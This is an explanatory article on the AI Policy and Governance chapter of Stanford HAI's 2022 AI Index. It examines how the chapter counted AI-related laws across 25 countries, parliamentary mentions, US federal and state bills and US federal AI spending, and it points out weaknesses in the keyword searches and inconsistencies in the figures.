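# The AI Policy and Governance Chapter of Stanford's 2022 AI Index: Counting AI Laws in 25 Countries

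## What the chapter is and what it set out to measure

The AI Index is an annual report of statistics about artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The fifth edition came out in March 2022. Its Chapter 5, Stanford HAI's *AI Policy and Governance* (2022), mostly covers the laws, bills and debates in which governments mention AI, and what the US government spends on it. The best-known finding is that the number of laws containing the words "artificial intelligence", across 25 countries, rose from 1 in 2016 to 18 in 2021. A law counted if the phrase appeared, in the country's own language, anywhere in its title or text, even if the law was not about AI.

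The index began in November 2017 as an offshoot of the One Hundred Year Study on AI, which Eric and Mary Horvitz had endowed at Stanford three years earlier. Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, thought people were "flying blind" when they discussed AI and wanted a factual way to measure it, as Stanford News reported in *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017). The first edition tracked measures such as academic papers, course enrollment, startups and job openings. Shoham considered it too centered on the United States and saw room to add government investment. The 2022 chapter covers more countries and includes government spending, but only by the United States.

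A steering committee of academics and people from industry runs the index. In 2022 its co-directors were Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic and the OECD, and Ray Perrault of the research institute SRI International. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) describes the mission as providing "unbiased, rigorously vetted, and globally sourced data" to policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the public. The institute describes the index as independent, though technology companies have helped fund it, including Google and Microsoft at the start and OpenAI by 2020. This funding matters little for a count of statutes on public websites, since anyone can repeat the search. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is the ninth edition, and Perrault is still one of the two chairs.

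### What was new in 2022

The team listed the 25-country legislative data among the new features of the fifth edition and made it one of the eight "top takeaways", under the heading "More global legislation on AI than ever". Stanford HAI's press release of March 16, *The 2022 AI Index* (2022), said the index had broadened its tracking to 25 countries. That description slightly overstates the earlier coverage, because the 2021 edition did not count laws passed.

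*The AI Index 2021 Report* (Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2021) did count mentions of AI in legislatures. The consultancy McKinsey searched the debates of the US Congress, the UK Parliament and the Canadian House of Commons for "artificial intelligence" and, separately, for "machine learning". Bloomberg Government, a subscription data service, counted US Congress documents that used AI terms, without separating the bills that passed from those that did not. The same chapter also described the national AI strategies of more than 30 countries and regions, covered intergovernmental bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, and counted mentions of AI by 16 central banks.

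The 2022 edition added 22 legislatures and a measure of enacted law, but its policy chapter dropped coverage of strategies, intergovernmental bodies and central banks. The new in-house searches also used only the term "artificial intelligence", leaving out "machine learning".

### Two halves and nine measures

The first half of the chapter is about policymaking and the second is about US public investment in AI. Nearly all of the data came from the AI Index team, Bloomberg Government, and a federal research program called NITRD (Networking and Information Technology Research and Development).

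| Measure | Source of the data | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related laws in 25 countries | AI Index searches | 2016–21 |
| US federal AI-related bills, proposed and passed | AI Index searches | 2015–21 |
| US state AI-related bills | Bloomberg Government | 2012–21 |
| US congressional documents that mention AI | Bloomberg Government | 2001–21 |
| Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings, 25 countries | AI Index searches | 2016–21 |
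| AI policy papers from 55 US-based organizations | AI Index tracking | 2018–21 |
| US nondefense budget for AI research | NITRD | Fiscal years 2018–22 |
| US defense research budget for AI | Bloomberg Government; Department of Defense | Fiscal years 2020–22 |
| US federal contract spending on AI | Bloomberg Government | Fiscal years 2000–21 |

Only two of the nine measures cover countries other than the United States. The team ran its own searches for both, and an outsider can check them fairly easily because the appendix lists the website and search term for each country, and usually the filters. Bloomberg Government's figures are harder to check. For contracts, the appendix gives the number of keywords (more than 100) but doesn't list them.

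NITRD coordinates computing research across its 25 member federal agencies. Its numbers come from the agencies' own budget reporting, which the White House sent to Congress in the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2022 Budget* (2021). The numbers exclude classified research by the defense and intelligence agencies.

According to its overview, the chapter examines which AI subtopics, "from privacy to ethics", get the most legislative attention, but it does not sort the laws or bills by subject. It describes seven laws in a table as examples and breaks down the policy papers by topic, but legislators did not write those papers.

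### Bills, laws, rules and debates

A bill is a proposed law. In the United Kingdom, it becomes an act once both Houses of Parliament have approved it and it has received Royal Assent, according to the government's guide *Legislative process*. In the United States, the last step is usually the president's signature. The chapter's charts use "AI-related bills" for both proposals and enacted laws, which can mislead readers. The 18 "bills" of 2021 in the 25-country chart are laws, while nearly all of the 130 US federal "bills" from the same year never became law.

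Legislatures often pass acts that leave the details to someone else. The Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation* defines secondary legislation as law that a person or body other than parliament, usually a minister, makes under powers from a "parent" act. UK Parliament's *What is Secondary Legislation?* gives the example of a minister banning a new substance by adding it to a list under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, with no need for a new act. The American counterpart is the agency rule. Congress gives an agency authority over, say, medical devices or aircraft, and the agency writes the binding requirements.

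The AI Index team set out to count only laws passed by national legislatures. It left regulations, standards, and anything adopted by supranational bodies for future editions. This is a large omission for a chapter on AI policy and governance. Ten of the 25 countries belong to the European Union, which makes much of their binding law on data and product safety, and in the United States an agency can change what a company may do with an AI product without Congress passing a new law.

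Legislative proceedings are records of what a legislature does and what its members say there, such as minutes, transcripts of debates, the UK's Hansard and the US Congressional Record. A mention is a search hit in these records. It shows only that AI came up, whether the speaker wanted to fund it, ban it or criticize it in passing. The chapter also has a chart of mentions in the "U.S. Congressional Record", but Bloomberg Government built it from bills, committee reports and reports by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which prepares research for members of Congress. The 25-country count includes the debates in Congress.

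### Requests, funding and contracts

The second half of the chapter mixes figures from different stages of government spending. The president requests a sum, Congress enacts funding that may be higher or lower, and agencies then commit the money and pay it out. Congress provides budget authority, which the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) explains as the amount available to an agency for a specific purpose. In the 2021 edition, civilian agencies' AI research budget for fiscal year 2020 was $973.5 million as requested and $1.1 billion after Congress had acted and agencies had made transfers. In the 2022 chapter's budget charts, only the last bar, for fiscal year 2022, is a request.

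Contract spending is what agencies pay private companies for goods and services, whichever part of the budget the money comes from. If a defense research program hires a contractor, the same dollars may be counted in both the research figure and the contract figure, so a total of the chapter's spending figures would mean very little.

### How a keyword count works and errs

Seven of the nine measures, all except the NITRD budget and the policy papers, are based on keyword counts. Someone chooses a term and a set of documents, runs the search, and counts what matches. In the law count, a two-hundred-page act with one line on AI counts as much as an act entirely about AI.

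Searching for "artificial intelligence" can produce two kinds of error. A false positive is a document that matches the search but isn't really about AI, such as a budget act with a single AI grant in it. The chapter similarly warns that companies may add fashionable keywords to their contract applications, so some "AI" contracts contain little AI. A false negative is a document that governs AI without using the term. For example, the search can miss a statute on "automated decisions" or "driverless vehicles" even if it strictly regulates AI systems.

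Clark and Perrault, two of the people behind the index, knew that defining AI was a problem. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020), which came out of a workshop with more than 150 experts, put "What is AI?" first among six measurement problems because the definition affects every later figure. The 2022 chapter's definition varies by type of record. Its count of laws relies on one phrase, its count of state bills adds terms such as "machine learning" and "algorithmic bias", and its contract data relies on a hundred-odd keywords combined with government product codes.

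The AI Index's earlier count of research papers shows how much a definition can miss. For the 2021 edition, the team used a database that tagged papers by field, and the narrow tag for AI caught only 25% of the 2020 papers from AAAI, one of the field's main conferences. The team then tried a broader definition from the OECD that also included machine learning. The totals changed, but *The AI Index 2021 Report* found the overall trends "very similar".

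A keyword search that misses most of its target can still get the direction of a trend right, provided it misses about the same share every year. But that share may change as words go in and out of fashion. When the 2022 edition appeared, Teemu Roos, a professor of AI at the University of Helsinki, noticed that some of its curves had turned down, especially those for conferences, and wondered whether researchers were just "not labeling every other thing as 'AI'", as InfoQ reported in *Stanford University Publishes AI Index 2022 Annual Report* (2022). Legislators can do the opposite and start to write "artificial intelligence" where they would once have written "software" or "automated systems". The law count would then rise with no change in what the laws do. A few mislabeled items would also distort a count of 18 laws much more than a count of tens of thousands of papers.

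The countries' totals also used different units of counting. In McKinsey's searches for the 2021 edition, a British or Canadian member who mentioned AI in two separate remarks during one debate was counted twice. In the US figures, the whole event was counted once, however many speakers mentioned AI. Differences between the three countries' totals therefore reflected these counting rules as well as how often legislators discussed AI.

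Mishra and colleagues recorded that, at the 2019 workshop, the economist Susan Athey advised choosing short-term measures that are good predictors of the long-term outcome that matters. For AI governance, that outcome might be safer products or fewer wrongful decisions. The 2022 chapter presents no evidence linking its counts, even if they are correct, to such outcomes. It describes its mention counts more modestly, as a barometer of legislative interest.

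### The policy paper count

The chapter's smallest measure is a count of AI policy papers from 55 organizations based in the United States or with a strong presence there. The team counted research papers, research reports, briefs and blog posts that addressed AI issues and made specific recommendations to policymakers. The total reached 273 in 2020, then fell 23% to 210 in 2021, which Stanford HAI called a slight decrease.

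The list had 19 think tanks, including Brookings, RAND and the Heritage Foundation; 14 university programs; nine civil society groups and associations, including Amnesty International and the engineers' association IEEE; nine companies and consultancies; and four government agencies. Stanford HAI, which publishes the index, was one of the university programs, so the index counted its publisher's own output. The list also included Google, OpenAI and McKinsey, all sponsors of the index by 2020, and the Congressional Research Service, whose reports are also counted as congressional documents.

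The 2022 appendix describes the list as an expansion from 36 organizations the year before. The 2021 appendix gives that number too, but it names 42 organizations, matching the figure in that edition's main text, so the list actually grew from 42 to 55. The team presumably searched the earlier years for the 13 additions, since the chart starts in 2018, but the 2022 appendix does not describe this step. If the team did not do this, the drop in 2021 was steeper than the chart shows.

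Stanford HAI offered the total as a proxy for general interest in AI within US policymaking. It is closer to a measure of how much a chosen set of institutions published, and a blog post counts the same as a long report. The breakdown by subject is probably more useful. Across 2019 and 2020, the most common main topics were innovation and technology, international affairs and security, and industry and regulation, while ethics was mostly a secondary topic. In 2021, ethics was in the top three, along with innovation and technology and the combined category of privacy, safety and security. Energy and the environment got very little attention in either edition.

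## Laws and parliamentary mentions in 25 countries

The AI Index team at Stanford HAI looked for national laws containing "artificial intelligence" by searching a parliamentary or legal website for each country. The searches usually covered the full text of the laws. The results cover 2016 to 2021, although the appendix gives the period as 2015 to 2021.

The searches found 55 laws. The United States passed 13, Russia six, and Belgium, Spain and the United Kingdom five each. France, Italy and South Korea passed four each, Japan three, China two, and Brazil, Canada, Germany and India one each. The team found none in the other 11 countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland.

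Of the 18 laws passed in 2021, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States passed three each, Belgium and Russia two each, and five other countries one each. The United States had passed three every year since 2018, so any growth after that year came from other countries. The counts are so small that one more law would have tied Belgium or Russia for first.

### The chapter's own examples

A table in the chapter describes seven of the 55 laws. The team picked them to show the range of issues, not at random, so they can't be used to estimate what share of the 55 are really about AI. They do show that the definition includes laws mainly about other subjects, since two of the seven are about AI and the other five deal with it in a provision or a few words.

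Russia's law of April 2020 is the clearest case of an AI law, since it would count under any definition. According to *Russia's New Law Encourages Implementation of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies in Moscow* (2020), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, it set up a special legal framework for AI in Moscow from July 2020 to July 2025. The law defines AI and covers technologies such as computer vision and speech recognition. It also lets AI systems process anonymized personal data for government work and some commercial purposes.

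The American example, the *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020), or IOGAN Act, is also about AI, but it only just matches the search. It deals with deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or audio. A generative adversarial network is a machine learning method that trains two neural networks against each other, one to produce fakes and the other to detect them. The act directs the National Science Foundation to support research on manipulated content, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to support work on measurements and standards. It places no duties on companies that make deepfake tools.

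The phrase "artificial intelligence" appears four times in the IOGAN Act, three times in the opening findings and once in a definition at the end. It does not appear in the sections that set out the agencies' duties. If Congress had dropped the findings and written only "machine learning" in the definition, the act would have had the same practical effect but would not have counted as an AI-related law.

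Canada's example is a budget act, the Parliament of Canada's *Budget Implementation Act, 2017, No. 1* (2017). Section 115 allows a payment of up to $125 million to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research for a national AI strategy, while the rest covers matters such as income tax, public debt and student aid. The finance minister had also introduced a separate bill for the payment, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-43* (2017), with "artificial intelligence" in its title. If Parliament had passed that bill instead, Canada's total would still have been one, but the law would have looked much more like an AI law.

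The British example has even less to do with AI. The Supply and Appropriation (Main Estimates) Act 2020 authorizes a year's spending across government, including about £68 billion for the Department for Education's current spending. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, gets about £22.9 million. Its permitted uses of this money include exploring AI as a way to improve marking, but the act sets aside no specific sum for that. Parliament passes an act of this kind every year, so the count could go up by one each year if the mention of AI stays in Ofqual's entry.

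China's 2019 health law mentions AI in Article 49, under which the state promotes the use of big data and AI in medicine, according to the official translation, China Daily's *Basic Medical and Health Care and the Promotion of Health* (2019). The law has 110 articles, according to the UN Environment Programme's summary, *Promotion of Basic Medical and Health Care*. Article 49 states a policy and sets no rules for hospitals that want to use AI systems.

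France's law of November 2021 aims to reduce the environmental footprint of digital technology. It has 36 articles, according to a record of the Assemblée nationale, and creates an observatory to study the effects of new technologies. *Amendement No 166*, proposed by the deputy Raphan (2021), added the words "and in particular artificial intelligence" so that the observatory would look especially at what AI could contribute to the environmental transition. This was France's only AI-related law of 2021, and without the amendment it might not have counted as one.

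The Belgian example should not have been counted, because it is a regional decree rather than a national law. It covers coaching for job seekers and has an ethics committee give advice if the authorities plan to use AI tools. Wallonia, Belgium's mainly French-speaking southern region, calls its regional laws "décrets", according to the Walloon think tank Institut Destrée (2021). The region's employment minister brought this one to the Walloon Parliament. The regional government's order carrying it out dates the decree to November 12, 2021 (Gouvernement wallon, 2022). Excluding the decree lowers the 2021 total from 18 to 17 and the six-year total from 55 to 54. Belgium's other four laws may include more decrees, since the appendix lists no filter that would have excluded them.

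### What the search missed

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which would ban some uses of AI and set requirements for systems that it classed as high-risk. The count left it out because it was still a proposal and because the European Union is not a country. A count by country would still leave it out after the EU adopted it in 2024. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so the ten EU members on the list could all come under a detailed AI law while their national totals stayed the same. Those totals would rise only if their parliaments passed their own laws to help carry it out.

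Some laws govern AI without naming it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. It can determine whether a bank may let software reject a loan application on its own, which makes it more relevant to many AI systems than most of the chapter's examples. The GDPR never uses the words "artificial intelligence", and the search would also miss a national law that copied Article 22.

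The count also excluded agency rules. At the end of 2021, China's internet regulator and three other agencies issued binding rules on the algorithms that recommend content to users. These rules put far more direct obligations on companies than Article 49 of the health law does, but only the health law counted. The 2021 total also leaves out the EU's proposal, though it includes the French environmental observatory and the Walloon job coaching.

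The count can also understate what a legislature has done, because each law counts once, however many AI provisions it contains. The US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 combines many separate measures. They include the National AI Initiative Act, which set up a federal program to coordinate AI research, and other AI provisions. The defense act still counts the same as the British act with its single phrase about marking exams. If Congress had passed the National AI Initiative Act separately, the same provisions would have counted as two laws.

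Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* acknowledges in a footnote that it may undercount AI legislation, because a large bill, such as the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, can contain several smaller ones about AI. A legislature that passes a few very long acts therefore tends to score lower than one that passes the same provisions in many short ones.

### How the searches differed

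Each country's website has its own search function and filters, so the team could not run the same search for all 25 countries. Some settings were narrower than the definition and others were broader.

| Country | Search setting in the appendix | Likely effect | Laws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Acts under two parliamentary departments | Leaves out most acts | 0 |
| Belgium | No filter listed | Lets in regional laws | 5 |
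| China | Laws from the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Leaves out laws passed by the full congress | 2 |
| Germany | Statutes and ordinances now in force | Lets in government ordinances, leaves out repealed laws | 1 |
| India | Google search of the legal database | Depends on Google's coverage | 1 |
| Singapore | Current acts and subsidiary legislation | Lets in secondary legislation, leaves out repealed laws | 0 |
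| South Africa | Google search of the government website | Depends on Google's coverage | 0 |
| Spain | Laws issued by the head of state | Keeps out regional laws | 5 |
| United Kingdom | Public general acts and statutory instruments | Lets in secondary legislation | 5 |

Australia's filter setting is probably the most damaging. The filter lists only the departments of the House of Representatives and the Senate, which are the staffs that run the two chambers. Government departments such as health and defense administer nearly all of the country's acts. If the team applied the filter as the appendix describes it, the search skipped almost every law that might contain an AI provision, and Australia's count of zero is very weak evidence about the country's AI legislation.

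The Indian database could search only the titles of laws, and the South African website returned no results, apparently because it did not search the full text. The team searched both sites with Google instead. This was a reasonable workaround, but Google finds only pages it has indexed and may miss long or scanned documents. South Africa's zero could mean that no law mentions AI or that Google missed one that does.

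In the United Kingdom, the search included statutory instruments, the main form of secondary legislation. They don't fit the chapter's definition because Parliament doesn't pass them as laws. The team may have removed them by hand, but the appendix doesn't mention this. If any stayed in, the UK's total is too high compared with those of countries where the team searched only acts. Its three-way tie for first place in 2021 could depend on a single instrument.

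In Germany and Singapore, the team searched only the law now in force, which causes a different problem. Databases of current law usually merge later amendments into the text of each law. A law passed in 2017 and since repealed would not appear, and a 2021 amendment that added AI to a much older statute might appear only under the older date. The appendix does not explain how the team dated these cases.

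The German search also seems to have been looser than the team intended. The appendix translates one of its settings as "entire word", but the German label means that a result must contain both words, though not necessarily together. A long statute with "künstliche" in one section and "Intelligenz" in another would match. This probably did little harm, since the team found only one German law and a quick look at each result would have caught any false match.

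Because of these differences, a country's rank in the law count is weak evidence of how active its legislature was. Spain and Belgium are tied at five, but Spain's filter excluded regional laws, while Belgium's search included at least one. Changes over time within a single country are more reliable, provided the team used the same settings every year.

### Mentions in parliamentary records

The team found 1,323 mentions of "artificial intelligence" in the countries' legislative proceedings in 2021, 7.7 times the 2016 level, which implies about 170 mentions in 2016. From 2016 to 2021, the United Kingdom had the most mentions with 939, about a fifth of the total, followed by Spain with 559, Japan with 466, the United States with 422 and Australia with 410. In 2021 alone, Spain had the most with 269, followed by the United Kingdom with 185 and the United States with 132.

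The mention counts are large enough that a few errors would not erase their rise, but the law count is more sensitive to errors. Some flaws do affect the trend in mentions. For example, the French records begin only in 2017, according to the appendix, so the 2016 baseline is slightly too low. But France had just 25 mentions in 2021, so adding a few to 2016 would hardly change the growth rate, which is much more reliable than the rankings.

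China's National People's Congress meets once a year and does not publish full proceedings, so the team searched only the premier's annual *Report on the Work of the Government*. A single report is hard to compare with a year of British debates. The count is described as covering 25 countries but is closer to a count of 24, because China is missing from both country charts. The 24 countries shown for 2021 account for all 1,323 mentions, and the six-year chart omits China even though Premier Li Keqiang's 2017 report mentioned AI.

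The website listed for Belgium in the appendix appears to belong to the parliament of the Brussels region, not the federal parliament. The team counted 120 mentions for Belgium over six years, more than the 111 for Canada. If the appendix lists the correct website, this compares a regional assembly with Canada's national House of Commons.

Many of the other searches covered only one chamber. The websites listed for Brazil, Canada, France, India, the Netherlands, Russia and Spain belong to the lower houses. The British, American, Irish, Australian and Japanese records cover both chambers, so the British total includes House of Lords debates, while the Canadian total excludes the Senate. Spain's second place is more impressive because its total came from one chamber.

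The unit of counting is also unclear, because the chapter describes the data in one place as proceedings that contain the keyword and in another as mentions. A debate in which members used the keyword 20 times could be one result or 20, depending on the website. The team used a filter called "references" for the United Kingdom, searched speeches and requests to speak for Germany, and searched plenary reports for the Netherlands. The 2021 edition had a similar problem, but with three legislatures instead of 25.

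The search may also have missed the usual Korean spelling of "artificial intelligence". The appendix gives the term with a space between the two words, but Koreans usually write them together. South Korea had only 21 mentions in six years, fewer than Denmark or New Zealand, which is surprising for a country that passed four AI-related laws in the same period.

Other entries in the appendix look like copying errors. The Finnish keyword is "tiedot", which means "data" or "information". The team can't have searched for this word, because it is so common that it would have produced far more than the 12 mentions reported for 2021. The entry for Brazil lists filters for federal laws, although the website is a database of speeches. These mistakes may not have changed the results, but nobody could reproduce the counts by following the printed instructions.

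The chapter also doesn't adjust for how much each legislature meets or publishes. A parliament that sits for 150 days a year has more chances to mention AI than one that sits for 40, even if its members care no more about it. Dividing mentions by sitting days or number of speeches would help, though differences in chambers and search tools would remain.

Comparing the two counts gives a rough check on both. Australia ranks fifth in mentions but has no AI-related laws, which fits the suspicion that the filter on its law search was too narrow. But Singapore ranks sixth, with 282 mentions, and also has no such laws, even though the team searched both its acts and its secondary legislation. A legislature can evidently discuss AI often without writing it into law, so Australia's zero could still be correct. Settling the question would require searching all Australian acts.

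## US bills and federal AI spending

The AI Index team found one bill containing "artificial intelligence" in the US Congress in 2015 and 130 in 2021. Three of the 130, or about 2%, became law, and these are the three US laws for 2021 in the 25-country count. State legislatures proposed 2 AI-related bills in 2012 and 131 in 2021, and passed 26 of the 131, or 20%.

The federal and state totals for 2021 are almost the same but come from different searches. Bloomberg Government's state search used more terms, such as "machine learning", so it could find bills that the federal search would miss. New Jersey assembly member Annette Quijano proposed the first two state bills, on driver's licenses for autonomous vehicles.

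Massachusetts proposed the most AI bills from 2012 to 2021, with 40, followed by Hawaii with 35 and New Jersey with 32. In 2021, Massachusetts proposed 20, Illinois 15 and Alabama 12, together over a third of that year's total. Forty states and the District of Columbia had proposed at least one bill. Stanford HAI reported the count as 41 of the 50 states, but its map shows ten states with none.

Democrats sponsored 79 of the 131 state bills in 2021 and Republicans sponsored 40. The chapter does not explain the other 12. In 2018, the gap between the parties was only two bills. The 2021 gap also depends on which legislatures produced the most bills, since 35 came from Massachusetts and Illinois, which both had large Democratic majorities. Republican states have since become active too. In 2026, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed laws on companion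 chatbots or similar products (Tech Policy Press, 2026).

### The 1-in-50 error

The chapter's highlights page mistakenly gives the federal rate, 1 in 50, as the share of state AI bills that passed in 2021. The main text correctly gives 1 in 5 for the states and 1 in 50 for Congress.

Morgan Lewis' *Increases in Global Artificial Intelligence Legislation Noted in AI Report*, a law firm's blog post, avoids the error and gives the correct passage rates of 2% for Congress and 20% for the states. But it describes the rise from 2 to 131 state bills as a rise in US bills generally, then says Congress passed only 2% of "the proposed bills", as if both numbers referred to the same bills. It also opens by claiming that more AI legislation was proposed worldwide in 2021 than ever before, although the global count covers only laws that passed.

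### What a passage rate measures

Congress can pass a bill until the end of the two-year Congress in which a member introduced it. The 117th Congress began in January 2021, so the 2% was an interim figure, and bills that had not passed by December still had a year left.

In the 2023 edition, Stanford HAI reported that the share of proposed federal AI bills that passed rose to 10% in 2022, with 88 proposed and 9 passed. Some of the nine may have been proposed in 2021, which would make the 2022 rate too high and the 2021 rate too low. Combining both years of the Congress avoids this problem. Using the 2023 edition's revised figure of 134 proposals for 2021, members proposed 222 bills over the two years and passed 12, or about 5%. In the 118th Congress, in 2023 and 2024, they proposed 392 and passed 5, or about 1%. Both two-year rates assume that Stanford HAI counted each bill as proposed only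 in the year it was introduced.

A low passage rate is also normal, since Congress passes only a few percent of all bills. Members often introduce the same bill in both the House and the Senate, which counts as two proposals but can produce only one law.

A bill that fails on its own can still become law as part of another bill. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) notes that the annual defense authorization act absorbs smaller bills that members had first proposed separately. The National AI Initiative Act became law this way. A count by bill records each absorbed proposal as a failure and the defense act as a single success, so the share of AI proposals that became law in some form is higher than the passage rate.

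State rates have similar problems, and session rules vary by state. Massachusetts has two-year sessions, so its 20 bills from 2021 could still pass in 2022. Texas normally meets only in odd-numbered years, and a bill that fails there has to be reintroduced. The 20% rate combines bills from finished and unfinished sessions.

The share of AI bills that pass also depends on legislators' habits. AEI, a think tank, found that New York led in introducing bills on AI transparency and labeling but enacted little, while Texas passed 5 of its 19 bills on child safety and biometrics. A state where members file many bills to make a point will have a low passage rate even if it passes several important laws. Budget acts raise the rate because legislatures nearly always pass them. California's 2022–23 budget counted as an AI-related law because it gave $1.3 million to a campus childcare center, partly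 for an "artificial intelligence mixed-reality classroom".

### Later bill counts

Each row below gives the figures as Stanford HAI first published them for that year.

| Year | Edition | Federal bills proposed | Federal bills passed | State bills proposed | State bills passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 130 | 3 | 131 | 26 |
| 2022 | 2023 | 88 | 9 | 60 | 21 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 181 | 1 | 150 | 38 |
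| 2024 | 2025 | 221 | 4 | — | 131 |
| 2025 | 2026 | — | — | — | 150 |

State proposals appear to fall by half in 2022 because the AI Index team changed how it counted them. For the 2023 edition, the team stopped using Bloomberg Government's data and searched the 50 state legislatures' websites itself for the single term "artificial intelligence". This narrower search found 36 state laws for all of 2016–21, whereas Bloomberg Government had found 26 in 2021 alone.

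The 2025 edition broadened the definition again by adding laws from a tracker run by MultiState, a company that follows state legislation, including laws that did not contain the phrase. That may be why the total for 2023 rose from 38 laws in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) to 49 in the 2025 edition. The latest total, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), is 150 state laws in 2025, up from fewer than 10 in 2020.

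MultiState's own totals are lower. *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, from its AI policy service, counts 99 state laws in 2024 and 144 in 2025. MultiState's total grew by 45% in a year and Stanford HAI's by 15%. MultiState's count of bills grew even faster, from 634 to 1,208, so the share that passed in the same year fell from 16% to 12%.

These differences are unsurprising, because bill counts depend heavily on how central AI must be for a bill to be included. CAID (2026), which runs another tracker of state AI legislation, lists 108 AI-related bills in Colorado from 2021 to early 2026, but AI was the primary subject of only 38.

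### Mentions in Congress

Bloomberg Government counted 17 mentions of AI in the 114th Congress (2015–16), 149 in the 115th, and 506 in the 116th (2019–20). It had counted 295 in the 117th by the end of 2021, halfway through the session. At that pace the total would reach 590, which is why Stanford HAI considered the 117th Congress "on track" for a record.

These numbers come from bills and reports and leave out floor debates. They therefore do not measure time or discussion, though Stanford HAI introduced them by writing that Congress had devoted "increasing amounts of time to discussions of AI". Congressional Research Service staff write some of the reports, so a rise in the report numbers could reflect requests from a few members.

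Later editions don't show whether the projected record was reached, because Stanford HAI switched to counting only committee reports. That count was 73 for the full 117th Congress and 136 for the 118th. The 2026 edition uses another measure, the number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI, which rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. Industry supplied 37% of the witnesses in 2025, more than any other group.

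### Nondefense research

The chapter puts the nondefense AI research budget at $1.53 billion in fiscal year 2021, about 2.7 times the $560 million of 2018. This comparison overstates the growth because, according to a footnote in the chapter, the 2018 figure has no data for "AI crosscut", which is AI research within projects that have another main focus. NITRD, which compiles the data, counts this separately from "core AI", which is research mainly about AI.

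The 2.7 figure therefore compares one category in 2018 with two in 2021. A fairer starting point is 2019, when the budget was $1.11 billion. It grew 38% by 2021, which is still large for two years. Some of that growth may reflect changes in reporting, since NITRD first included the National AI Research Institutes in its figures in its fiscal 2022 report.

The figure for 2021 has also changed twice, from $1.53 billion in the 2022 edition to $1.75 billion in the 2023 edition and back to $1.53 billion in the 2024 edition. These changes affect whether the 2022 budget of $1.73 billion was an increase or a decrease. In its 2023 chapter, Stanford HAI called it a slight decline from the year before. IEEE Spectrum (2023), covering the same annual report, described it as a 13.1% increase, which is the result if 2021 was $1.53 billion.

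The label "nondefense" is doubtful too. The 2024 edition breaks the NITRD budget down by agency and includes the Department of Defense and its research agency, DARPA. For fiscal years 2023 and 2024, the agency figures add up to the published totals only if these two are included. For 2021, they add up to about $1.58 billion with the two and $1.06 billion without, so the $1.53 billion probably included some defense research. Stanford HAI dropped "nondefense" from the chart's title in the 2024 edition.

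### Defense research

The chapter gives two sets of figures for the Pentagon's research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) budget, one from the Pentagon and one from Bloomberg Government's keyword search.

| Fiscal year | Keyword search | Pentagon's own figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $8.68 billion | $0.93 billion |
| 2021 | $9.26 billion | $0.84 billion |
| 2022 (requested) | $10.0 billion | $0.87 billion |

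For 2022, the keyword figure is more than 11 times the Pentagon's $874 million. From 2020 to 2022, AI research grew by 15% according to the keyword search but shrank by 6% according to the Pentagon.

Bloomberg Government searched the budget's line items for AI terms, found 500 matching activities, and added up their budgets. Stanford HAI suggests that the gap comes from differences in what counts as an AI item, and gives the example of a cyber defense project that uses AI. If such a project cost $100 million, including $8 million for AI software, a keyword search that counts whole projects would add $100 million to the total, while counting only the AI component would add $8 million.

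The chapter's list of the five best-funded programs in 2021 supports this explanation. The five received $974 million, more than the Pentagon reported for all its AI research that year. Two are clearly AI programs: the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, with $137 million, and a software project on "algorithmic warfare", with $230 million. The other three, which received $607 million, are an Army program for rapid prototyping, a program to counter weapons of mass destruction, and one to modernize supercomputers. AI is probably a modest part of these three.

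The $10 billion is therefore closer to the cost of research projects that involve AI in some way, and is much too high as an estimate of spending on AI itself. The Pentagon's figure is a better estimate, though it may be too low if it leaves out AI work inside larger weapons programs. Stanford HAI deserves credit for publishing both numbers and warning about the gap between them.

The appendix values the 500 activities at $5.9 billion in 2021, not $9.26 billion, and the chapter does not explain the difference. The chapter's breakdown of the budget by military department fits the higher number, so $5.9 billion is more likely to be the mistake.

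### Contracts

Federal agencies spent $1.79 billion on AI-related contracts in 2021, down from a peak of $1.97 billion in 2020 but nearly double the $920 million they spent in 2018. The Pentagon spent $1.14 billion of the 2021 total, and the Department of Health and Human Services spent $234 million.

Contracts, like the research budget, can be only partly about AI. The Pentagon's largest AI-related contract in 2021, worth $70 million, was for vehicle prototypes. It covered autonomous vehicles, but also lighter vehicles, cybersecurity and energy storage.

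The text also says the Pentagon has spent $5.20 billion on AI contracts "since 2018". The chart with the same number covers 2000 to 2021, and the chapter's totals show that the chart's dates are right. Spending peaked in 2020, so spending in 2019 cannot have been above $1.97 billion, and all agencies together can have spent at most $6.65 billion from 2018 to 2021. The text lists a combined $7.83 billion for just five departments over those four years, so its figures must cover the longer period.

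The Pentagon's $5.20 billion was less than four times the $1.41 billion spent by NASA, the next highest spender, though the same passage describes it as about seven times as much. The Pentagon spent about seven times as much as Health and Human Services, which came third.

### How later editions changed the spending measures

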